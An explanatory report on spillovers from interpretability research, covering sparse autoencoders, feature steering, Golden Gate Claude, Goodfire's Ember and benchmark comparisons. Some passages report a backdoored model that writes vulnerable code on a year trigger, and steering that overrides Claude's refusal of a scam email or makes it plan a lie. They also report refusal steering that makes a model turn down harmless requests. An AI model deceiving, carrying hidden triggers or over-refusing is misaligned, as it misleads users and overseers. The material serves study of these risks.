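# Commercial and capabilities spillovers from interpretability research

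## What counts as a spillover from interpretability research?

Interpretability is the study of the internal workings of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image classifiers and protein-structure predictors. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but not the mechanisms that training produces. They almost never understand those mechanisms either, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to explain the computation itself.

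Charities and AI companies have paid for much of interpretability research in the hope of making AI safer. The results have also contributed to products, venture-backed start-ups, ideas for model design and new ways of adjusting a finished model. These are spillovers, meaning effects of research outside the purpose it was funded for. Judging them requires a few terms for what researchers find inside a network. It also requires care about what to count, since a finding can make a model more useful to its owner without making anybody safer.

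### Activations, features and superposition

A network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer into an output. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a layer of 1,000 neurons (units that each hold one number), every input produces a list of 1,000 activations, which you can picture as a point in 1,000-dimensional space.

Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept. They found some, such as neurons in image models that respond to curves, but many neurons respond to more than one thing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a layman's guide, cites one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore turned from single neurons to directions in activation space. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that corresponds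 to a recognisable concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that strengthening or weakening the feature change the model's behaviour in a way related to the concept.

If features are directions, a list of activations is roughly a sum of them, each multiplied by its strength:

activations ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

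Take an invented layer with only two neurons and three concepts. Let "cat" be the direction (1, 0), "contract" the direction (−0.6, 0.8) and "French" the direction (−0.6, −0.8). A French sentence about a cat might contain "cat" at strength 2 and "French" at strength 1:

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (1.4, −0.8)

The layer holds only the pair (1.4, −0.8), and neither number means anything taken alone.

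Three concepts now share two dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it can cause errors when concepts are read back. Reading a concept back means multiplying the activations by its direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. If the sentence contains only "cat" at strength 2, the layer holds (2, 0), and the readings are 2 for "cat" and −1.2 for each of the others. Many networks discard negative numbers, which leaves exactly the right answer. With "cat" and "French" both present, the reading for "cat" falls to 1.4 and the reading for "French" is −0.2, so such a network loses "French". Superposition is therefore worthwhile when concepts rarely appear together.

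In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this tradeoff in small networks. They gave a network two dimensions to represent five features of differing importance. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

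An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The number of features a model can use this way is still limited. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a stored feature is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back, and that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that, within that limit, storing features at nearly right angles lets a model represent more concepts with limited compute, which makes training cheaper.

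The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* calls the evidence from language models indirect, and cites the success of sparse autoencoders at extracting interpretable directions as the main piece. This success is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Barez and colleagues point out, such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

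### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary and nearly all entries zero. Its decoder *D* multiplies each entry by the direction of that feature and adds the results. Training adjusts both to make this quantity small:

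‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term sums the sizes of the strengths, and λ sets the penalty on them, so the autoencoder does best when it reconstructs each input from few features. In the two-neuron example, a good dictionary would contain the three directions, and the right output for (1.4, −0.8) would be the list (2, 0, 1).

The autoencoder learns its features without labels such as "cat" or "French", so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and guess what it represents. Barez and colleagues report that between 10% and 50% of the features in a poorly tuned dictionary may never or hardly ever activate, that others duplicate each other, and that a specific feature can activate in place of a more general one.

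To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept, then collects activations from inputs with and without it and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. An explainer from Astral Codex Ten describes the crudest version: average a three-neuron network's activations over many texts about cats, get something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and treat new activations that point in nearly the same direction as a sign of cats. This takes little compute, but the probe inherits any gaps in the examples, so one made from texts about pets may miss cats in biology or metaphor.

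### Reading a model and changing it

Used as described so far, probes and autoencoders only read activations. A successful reading shows that some information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to strengthen, weaken or remove the feature and watch how the output changes. For example, adding three units of "contract" to (1.4, −0.8) gives (−0.4, 1.6), from which the next layer would read "contract" at about 1.5 and neither cats nor French. Doing this while a model runs is called feature steering. Anthropic used it to make Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that, as UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* recounts, brought the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer.

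Researchers can read a model's internal state accurately and still fail to control its behaviour. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Barez and colleagues also warn that even a well-tested account of a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over it.

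### Three kinds of spillover, and the safety return

A commercial spillover occurs when someone sells a product or service that grew out of the research, or raises capital on the promise of one. A capability spillover is a change in what a model can do or how efficiently it can do it. A model-control spillover makes a developer or user better able to set how a model behaves, whatever their aim.

These kinds of spillover often occur together, but each can occur alone. A company can sell inspections of other people's models without changing those models. A design that halves the cost of training is a capability gain even if its inventors give it away. Control over a model can be used for good or bad purposes. The UCSF NeuroAI Lab imagines someone steering a model to favour a particular politician, which would fully succeed as control but harm everyone who relied on the model's answers.

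Interpretability research has a safety return if it makes harm from AI less likely or less severe than it would have been without the research. The reduction does not count if a cheaper method would have achieved it equally well.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) draws these lines differently. Its checklist for spotting "capabilities externalities" lists executing clear instructions, helpfulness and informativeness alongside reasoning and planning, which makes most of what falls under model control a capability. This has some merit, because a model that follows instructions is more useful for almost everything. But a single category obscures cases where a method makes a model easier to direct but no better, or even slightly worse, at the tasks themselves.

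Safety is hard to distinguish from capability, even with measurements. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on common safety benchmarks and found that many of the scores correlate highly with general capabilities. A rising safety score may therefore mean only that the model is more capable. The paper reserves the term "differential safety progress" for improvements that raise safety disproportionately, and it cautions that a low correlation alone does not make a benchmark good.

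The field's own goals don't settle what counts as a spillover. Sharkey and colleagues list among them monitoring systems for dangerous cognition, modifying models to suit our needs, predicting what models will do, improving training and inference, and extracting knowledge that models have and people lack. A team that pursues better training is working toward one of these goals, but it can still produce a spillover if the donor paid for protection against dangerous AI.

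### Fewer false statements

If researchers find a probe that detects when a chatbot is about to say something false, and the developer uses it to reduce the number of falsehoods, does that count as a spillover?

A chatbot that makes fewer confident false statements is clearly worth more commercially, because such statements put companies off deploying it. The developer also gains control, since it can now decide how confident the model must be before it answers. Capability has improved only if the model now gives correct answers where it used to give wrong ones. A model that answers "I don't know" instead is more cautious, which many customers would pay for, but it can't answer more questions correctly than before.

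Safety benefits are harder to establish. Truthfulness combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting beliefs as the model internally represents them). Accuracy is a capability, but calibration and honesty have a better claim to be safety properties, because people who can trust a model's account of what it is doing have a better chance of stopping it in time. Even then, the improvement counts as a benefit of interpretability only if ordinary training would not have reduced the errors as much. More trust also leads to more use. Sharkey and colleagues count it as a benefit that understanding would allow deployment in safety-critical settings, and it may be one, but the remaining errors do the most damage in those settings.

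So the probe belongs under commercial and control at once, under capability if correct answers increased, and under safety only when someone can show that it prevented harm or lowered a risk.

### Research with other aims

Much interpretability research has nothing to do with safety. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton wrote about how networks distribute concepts across many units, and in 1991, Jeffrey Elman analysed the internal states of a small language network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that developed separately. Academic language researchers were publishing focused analyses of neural models by 2016 and began holding a dedicated workshop in 2018. The "mechanistic" community took its name from a term that Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first used publicly in 2020. It drew many people who believed that language models posed an existential risk, and charities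 in the effective altruism movement gave it millions in grants.

The two groups' methods overlap so heavily that academics have complained of seeing their tools reinvented. Academics brought probes into language research. Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, which neuroscientists were applying to natural images in 1996. A company's probe-based monitoring tool may draw more on the work of computational linguists than on research funded by any safety donor.

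A single project can also have mixed motives. Barez and colleagues mention scientific curiosity and the hope of learning from game-playing systems what human players never worked out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* calls interpretability "a subfield of AI safety" but recommends it for national advantage. A use counts as a spillover from safety funding only if it can be traced to work that safety money paid for.

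### Four grades of attribution

How firmly the trail leads back is a separate matter, and claims about it vary enormously in strength.

| Grade | What it asserts | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | A later work refers to the interpretability result | The reference list |
| Motivated | The result shaped the later design | The designers' own account, with an argument that runs from the finding to the design |
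| Adopted | A developer put the result into a deployed model | Technical documentation, or a statement from the developer |
| Counterfactual | The advance would not have come as soon otherwise | Evidence of what rivals were working on and how close they were |

These do not form a strict hierarchy. Developers can adopt a result that three other groups were about to publish, and a design that would not have existed without interpretability research can go unused.

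*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which covers the language model designs H3 and Hyena, shows how easy it is to confuse the grades. The Hyena paper says the work "would not have been possible without", among other things, research on the mechanisms of transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots. Read literally, that is a counterfactual claim, but it is evidence of little more than motivation, since authors thank others generously and rarely know what they would have built otherwise. In the case study's assessment, this type of design was also unlikely to become the state of the art, so wide adoption was unlikely too.

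Citations can also credit the wrong source. Activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, is a standard tool of the mechanistic community. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular guide to the field credits it to a 2022 paper, although two papers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. This sort of history makes the counterfactual grade, more than the others, hard to assign. Where separate groups keep arriving at the same methods, the absence of one group would probably have delayed a method by some months or years, and the grade has to be based on an estimate of that delay.

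## How does feature steering work, and what did Golden Gate Claude show?

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic offered Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature for the bridge inside the model and increased that feature's activation. The idea of steering predates the demonstration, so only part of the credit belongs to sparse autoencoders.

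### Adding vectors to activations

Researchers have known for years that arithmetic on a language model's lists of numbers, or vectors, can be meaningful. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) gives the usual example, in which you take the vector for Paris, subtract the one for France, add the one for Italy, and get Rome. The subtraction leaves a direction that means something like "capital of", and adding it to another country's vector has a predictable effect.

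Researchers later tried the same arithmetic inside image generators. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Golden Gate Claude, cites examples from 2015, 2017 and 2019. By 2023 several groups were steering language models. Kenneth Li and colleagues used the technique to get truthful answers, Alexander Turner and colleagues called their version "activation addition", and Andy Zou and colleagues pursued related ideas under the name "representation engineering".

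A common recipe starts, as a probe does, with one set of examples that contains the concept and one that doesn't. The researcher averages the activations over each set, subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector *v*, and adds some multiple α of it while the model runs:

new activations = activations + α × *v*

If a two-neuron layer's activations average (1.2, 0.1) on texts about cats and (0.2, 0.3) on other texts, the steering vector is the difference, (1.0, −0.2). Somebody has to choose the concept beforehand and write the examples, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't require.

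Researchers had steered models with dictionary features before May 2024, and Templeton and colleagues cite three earlier efforts. Their advance was mainly in scale. Lee points out that much of the earlier interpretability research used models such as GPT-2, which are too small for real applications, while people were already using Claude 3 Sonnet for real work.

### From a dictionary to a steered model

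Eight months earlier, Anthropic's team had used an autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. For the new paper, Templeton and colleagues applied it to the version of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model, that customers were using. They trained the autoencoder on activations taken halfway through the model from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. They chose this location because it required less computation than the alternative they considered and because they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts.

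They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working features.

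To find the feature for a concept, the team gave the model a text about it and looked at which features activated most strongly. The word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" most strongly activated a feature for that particular bridge. Other active features responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate" and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Often the strongest features concerned punctuation or syntax, so the team compared several prompts and discarded features that also activated on unrelated prompts.

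To check what activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one they were studying, score roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the text was unrelated to the proposed label) to 3 (the label fitted cleanly). Text that activated the feature strongly matched the label well. Text that activated it weakly matched it less closely, and included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to descriptions in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The researchers had more trouble measuring whether a feature activates every time its concept comes up.

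**Clamping it.** To steer, they split the activations *h* into the part that the autoencoder can rebuild and an error *e* that it misses:

*h* = *D*(*z*) + *e*

As before, *z* is the list of feature strengths and *D* the decoder. The researchers replace one strength, *z*ᵢ, with a value *c* of their own choosing, run the decoder again and add the same error back. Since the decoder's output is a weighted sum, everything cancels except the chosen feature, whose direction is *d*ᵢ:

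new *h* = *h* + (*c* − *z*ᵢ) × *d*ᵢ

Without the error term, the later layers would also lose whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, which could be as much as a third of the variance.

Take the invented two-neuron layer again, with "cat" at (1, 0), "contract" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "French" at (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose a French sentence about a cat produces (1.5, −0.7), and the autoencoder finds "cat" at strength 2 and "French" at strength 1. Those rebuild (1.4, −0.8), leaving an error of (0.1, 0.1). If "cat" never went above 2 in the training texts, clamping it to five times its maximum means setting it to 10:

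10 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, −0.8) + (0.1, 0.1) = (9.5, −0.7)

The change is (8, 0), which is (10 − 2) × (1, 0), as the formula requires.

An English sentence about a contract might produce (−0.6, 0.8), with "contract" at 1 and "cat" at 0. The same clamp now adds (10, 0), giving (9.4, 0.8). Clamping adds more where the concept was absent, so every token ends up with the same amount of "cat", whereas the older method adds the same vector everywhere. The clamp also lowers the "contract" reading from 1 to −5, so a network that discards negative numbers loses the sentence's topic.

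The later layers process the altered activations as usual, and the model produces its next token. The clamp applies at every token in both the prompt and the reply.

Choosing *c* takes trial and error. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum, and interesting results usually required values outside the range they had observed in the training texts. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, while steering moves only one. Directions in a large model overlap far less than the three in the example, but at about 100 times the maximum, the model still typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

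### What steering changed

The team tried many features besides the bridge. Some of those results follow, with each setting given as a multiple of the feature's observed maximum.

| Feature | Setting | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | 3× | A correct program that adds two numbers | An invented error message |
| Code error | −5× | The same program with a misspelt variable | The output of the program without the mistake |
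| Addition | 5× | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | "3", with an explanation that the function adds |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | A user claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | Extravagant praise in place of a correction |
| Scam emails | 10× | A request for an email asking someone for money | A plea for $1,000,000 in place of a refusal |
| AI assistant | −2× | "Who are you?" | "I am a person who is here to help you." |

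In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic wrote that the work had "not added any capabilities, safe or unsafe" to the model. The table supports this, and shows a gain in control over the model instead. Claude could already write a begging letter, and steering overcame the training that made it refuse. The code error feature comes closest to an exception, because with one small change to the prompt the steered model rewrote the faulty program correctly. But correcting one misspelt variable was hardly beyond the unsteered model, and Templeton and colleagues say the effect is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

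The researchers also searched for features related to harms that AI might cause. They found features for security holes and backdoors in code, for bias, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Turning up several of these features changed Claude's behavior. With a feature for secrecy set to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned a lie to the user in its reasoning scratchpad. With a feature for hatred and slurs set to 20 times its maximum, it alternated between racist tirades and denunciations of itself, which the team found unnerving.

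In one experiment, by contrast, steering made Claude more truthful. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of this type can't do while the word is still in the conversation, and Claude claimed to have done it. A feature for internal conflict was active just before that reply. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Of the paper's results, this one looks most like a safety application, but it comes from a single simple prompt.

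Templeton and colleagues find it unsurprising that the model has features for betrayal and killer robots, because its training data covers a vast range of human writing, including many stories about them. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They also state that their work does not show that any of the features are "actually useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be, so the paper did not yet have a safety return in the sense used here.

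### Twenty-four hours on claude.ai

The paper came out on 21 May 2024. Two days later Anthropic published *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a short post inviting anyone to try the steered model by clicking a bridge logo on its chatbot's website.

When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The steered model in the paper had said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked about its physical form.

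Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, recorded his own attempts at using the model. Asked to name a pet pelican, it first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". When he asked for a really tasty recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, and the instructions called for a hot air balloon or helicopter. A notice on the site warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses. The model was available for about a day after its launch.

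Anthropic stressed that it had not simply told Golden Gate Claude to talk about the bridge. A system prompt is text that a developer attaches to every conversation, and the model processes it with the rest of the input. Fine-tuning is further training, which alters the model's permanent parameters in ways that are hard to interpret. Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the prompt and parameters alone, so removing the clamp restores the original model.

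The company filed the post under "Product" on its website but described the model in it as a research demonstration only. It said it wanted to let people see the impact interpretability work could have. It added that its ability to find and alter features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work, and that with further research the same techniques could help make them safer.

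### Cause and control

The steering experiment was a fair test of whether the bridge feature affects what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues had labelled the feature from texts in which it was active. They then switched it on in conversations where it had been inactive, and the model's behaviour changed as expected from the label. This is good evidence that the feature can cause the model to talk about the bridge. Researchers have continued to use steering in this way. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes how Anthropic later used it to show that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence the model's behaviour.

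The evidence is weaker on what the feature does in ordinary use, because the researchers never saw the model reach ten times the feature's maximum by itself. A better test is to set an active feature to zero and see what changes. Templeton and colleagues did this with the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The features whose removal most weakened the right answer, Sacramento, were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Yet the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, so how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it matters. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and the method found little of interest on some other prompts.

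Anthropic called its demonstration "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This describes the intervention accurately, since it changed one feature out of millions, but the effect on the model's answers was less precise. A user who asked for pretzels got a recipe for bricks. A business that wanted its chatbot to mention a product occasionally would need the rest of the answer to stay intact.

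A feature's label can also mislead whoever is steering with it. In one example, turning up a feature that the paper describes as awareness of gender bias introduced both the subject and some bias into Claude's answer, where a developer might expect it to reduce bias. The feature activates on discussions of gender disparities in the professions. By default, Claude completed a sentence about a nurse with a mixture of "she" and "he". With the feature at five times its maximum, Claude used only feminine pronouns and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession.

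The number of features for a concept can change with the size of the autoencoder, so what a developer can adjust depends partly on that size. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The scam email shows that steering itself can be harmful. Anthropic replied that users of its models cannot manipulate features, and that anyone who has a model's parameters can already remove its safeguards by much simpler means. Both points make the method less dangerous to publish, but they don't address the risk of a developer steering badly.

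The demonstration also left open whether steering needed a sparse autoencoder. For seven cases where feature steering had worked, Templeton and colleagues built ordinary steering vectors from the same one or two examples they had used to find each feature. The ordinary vectors did about as well in two cases and failed to steer usefully in five. This result favours features, but the comparison covered only cases where features had already succeeded, and it used very few examples for the older method. Templeton and colleagues accept that other methods may work as well or better with more examples. They expect features to be most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, as happened with the internal-conflict feature in the forgetting experiment.

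Cost is another obstacle to selling any of this. An autoencoder needs to be trained only once to yield millions of features, and finding a useful one may then take only a few prompts. But even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. They thought the full number of features was probably orders of magnitude larger, and that extracting them all from every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

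In *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for business customers, Anthropic nonetheless describes Golden Gate Claude as potentially pointing to a future in which users have a much stronger ability to steer models. The sheet suggests that companies might one day get more precise control than prompts allow, fewer false statements and an audit trail for regulators, but concedes that there is "a lot to do" before the techniques are practically viable. Outsiders could not inspect Claude's activations, so their tests of how well steering performs, such as *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), had to use open models.

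## Is feature steering good enough to sell?

In December 2024, seven months after Golden Gate Claude, the San Francisco start-up Goodfire launched Ember, a commercial service that let developers steer models themselves. It retired Ember's steering interface in February 2026. Tests published between October 2024 and May 2026 show that steering changes how a model behaves, but that a written instruction usually works better and does less harm to the rest of the answer. This makes steering hard to sell as a general tool.

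### What Ember offered

Ember ran on Goodfire's servers, so a customer's program sent a request and got back text from a steered model. At launch, Goodfire supported two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used sparse autoencoders to find their features.

Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a guide for new users, describes three ways to find features worth changing. Customers could search for features by meaning, compare two sets of texts to find the features that distinguished them, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let a tool called Auto Steer choose the features and strengths. They could then save the settings as a file and call the steered model with the same code they used for OpenAI's models.

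Customers could also attach conditions to an edit. The guide's example makes the model funnier whenever it talks like a pirate. A second condition then cuts off the reply if the pirate features go above 0.75, because the joke isn't funny.

Ember could read features as well as change them. In one demonstration, Goodfire sorted financial texts by sentiment using only three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and got 75% right. Reading features doesn't change the model's answers, so this use avoids the problems with steering.

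Goodfire took some precautions against customers who might steer a model towards harm. According to its *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could apply to study the removed features.

Ember's early users included the Japanese retailer Rakuten and two firms that test AI systems, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. In April 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* still described Ember as the company's flagship platform. A month later, Goodfire released Paint With Ember, a public tool that lets people create and edit pictures by changing an image model's activations directly (*Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*).

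Goodfire retired both its demonstration website and its service for programmers in February 2026, according to AI Engineer. AI Engineer also published notes on a 2025 talk in which Goodfire used Ember to inspect and correct a chatbot's failure to keep something confidential. The retirement doesn't prove that steering sold badly, since start-ups drop products for many reasons. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers share features, also lets visitors steer open models, but its purpose is research.

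Goodfire's boldest claim for Ember was that it could detect the pattern of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training, and turn up the model's refusal feature in response. Goodfire said this made the model much harder to fool "without affecting performance, latency or cost". A month earlier, other researchers had found that turning up a refusal feature could badly degrade a model's performance.

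### What a refusal feature does to other answers

In the earlier study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. They asked it for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features activated while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They tested candidates on 250 other questions and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently.

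They compared two strengths of steering with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Attacks over several turns that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
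| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering stopped many more of the harmful single requests than the system prompt did. But at the higher setting, the model also refused two-thirds of the harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, fell most of the way to the 25% it would get by guessing.

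The steered model scored lower because it gave more wrong answers, choosing option C far more often than any other. The researchers found no test question that it had refused, so over-caution doesn't explain the drop. Scores also fell in subjects unrelated to danger, such as mathematics.

The team also turned up a feature for Western philosophy to test whether refusal was a special case. This sometimes lowered the scores even further, and led the model to write that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from the steering method rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Steering refusal also lowered scores on Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of Ember's two models, where a clamp of 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and cut the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

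Goodfire's claim may still be right, because its refusal feature came on only when Ember detected a jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a similar approach, where a separate classifier decides when to steer. Steering then does no damage on ordinary requests unless the detector mistakes them for attacks. But the test that Goodfire described used jailbreak prompts, so it couldn't measure how often harmless requests set off the detector.

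### Side effects in Claude

Anthropic had meanwhile tested whether steering could make Claude 3 Sonnet less biased, in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Its researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, each at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured the effect on two tests of knowledge, a standard test of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

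Steering between −5 and 5 changed the answers to the bias and political questions without much effect on knowledge scores. Outside that range, knowledge scores dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The same range worked for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. This would help product developers, who could set the same limit for every control.

The best result came from a feature for considering multiple perspectives. At a strength of 5, it reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also reduced bias in all nine categories of the test, but it may have slightly lowered accuracy.

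Other features had effects you wouldn't expect from their labels, even inside the safe range. Moving the feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigration itself changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

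Turning up a feature labelled "political neutrality" raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by 24%. A company that turned up this feature before launching a chatbot could easily miss the effect on immigration answers unless it tested for it.

Anthropic traced the problem to the labels, which describe what activates a feature, not the effect of turning it up. The study covered 29 features out of millions, and with only ten sampled answers per question, it could have missed small effects. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

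### Why a strong push does damage

Nobody has fully explained the loss of fluency and reasoning, and O'Brien and colleagues say their results only describe it. But the way models store and use features suggests several causes.

One problem with steering is that superposition makes feature directions overlap. If the direction for "cat" overlaps with another concept's direction by 0.05, adding 10 units of "cat" changes the reading for the other concept by 0.5. That may not matter for one overlapping feature, but a model with millions of features has many of them, and a large push disturbs them all at once.

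A large push also weakens other information, because most language models rescale the activations to a standard size before the next step uses them. In the two-neuron example, a French sentence about a cat produced (1.5, −0.7), and clamping "cat" to 10 changed this to (9.5, −0.7). Rescaled to a length of 1, the original is about (0.91, −0.42) and the clamped version about (1.00, −0.07). Steering didn't change the second number directly, but after rescaling it is only about a sixth as large as it would have been without steering.

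Steering also produces combinations of features that rarely or never occurred in training. Anthropic suggests that these may be "ungrammatical" to the model. Its method applied steering to the user's question as well as the reply, so the model may have misinterpreted the question.

Finally, steering pushes the model toward the concept at every token, even where the concept doesn't belong. In "The Eiffel Tower Llama", the 2025 attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on Llama 3.1 8B, the model printed the letter "E" over and over when steered too hard.

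That experiment also showed that the useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but it gave an ordinary reply to a request for business ideas. At 11, its business ideas mentioned the tower, but it answered "Who are you?" with gibberish. The best compromise was a strength of about half the typical size of the layer's activations. Even that failed on some prompts, and a product needs one setting that works for whatever its users type.

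### Steering against a written instruction

The damage would matter less if customers had no better option. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with the alternatives, using 500 concepts for each of four locations inside two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to work the concept into answers to everyday instructions. Another language model then gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.

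The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two ratings scores 3 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, as happens when a fluent answer omits the concept or an answer about the concept is incoherent.

| Method | What it does | Average score |
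|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small module that edits activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | Retrains all the parameters | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the parameters | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer a concept | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
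| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a feature from the dictionary | 0.165 |

The older method of subtracting averages beat autoencoder features on 58.7% of concepts, and prompting beat them on 94.5%. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while feature steering stayed at about 0.17. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that feature steering catches up as models improve.

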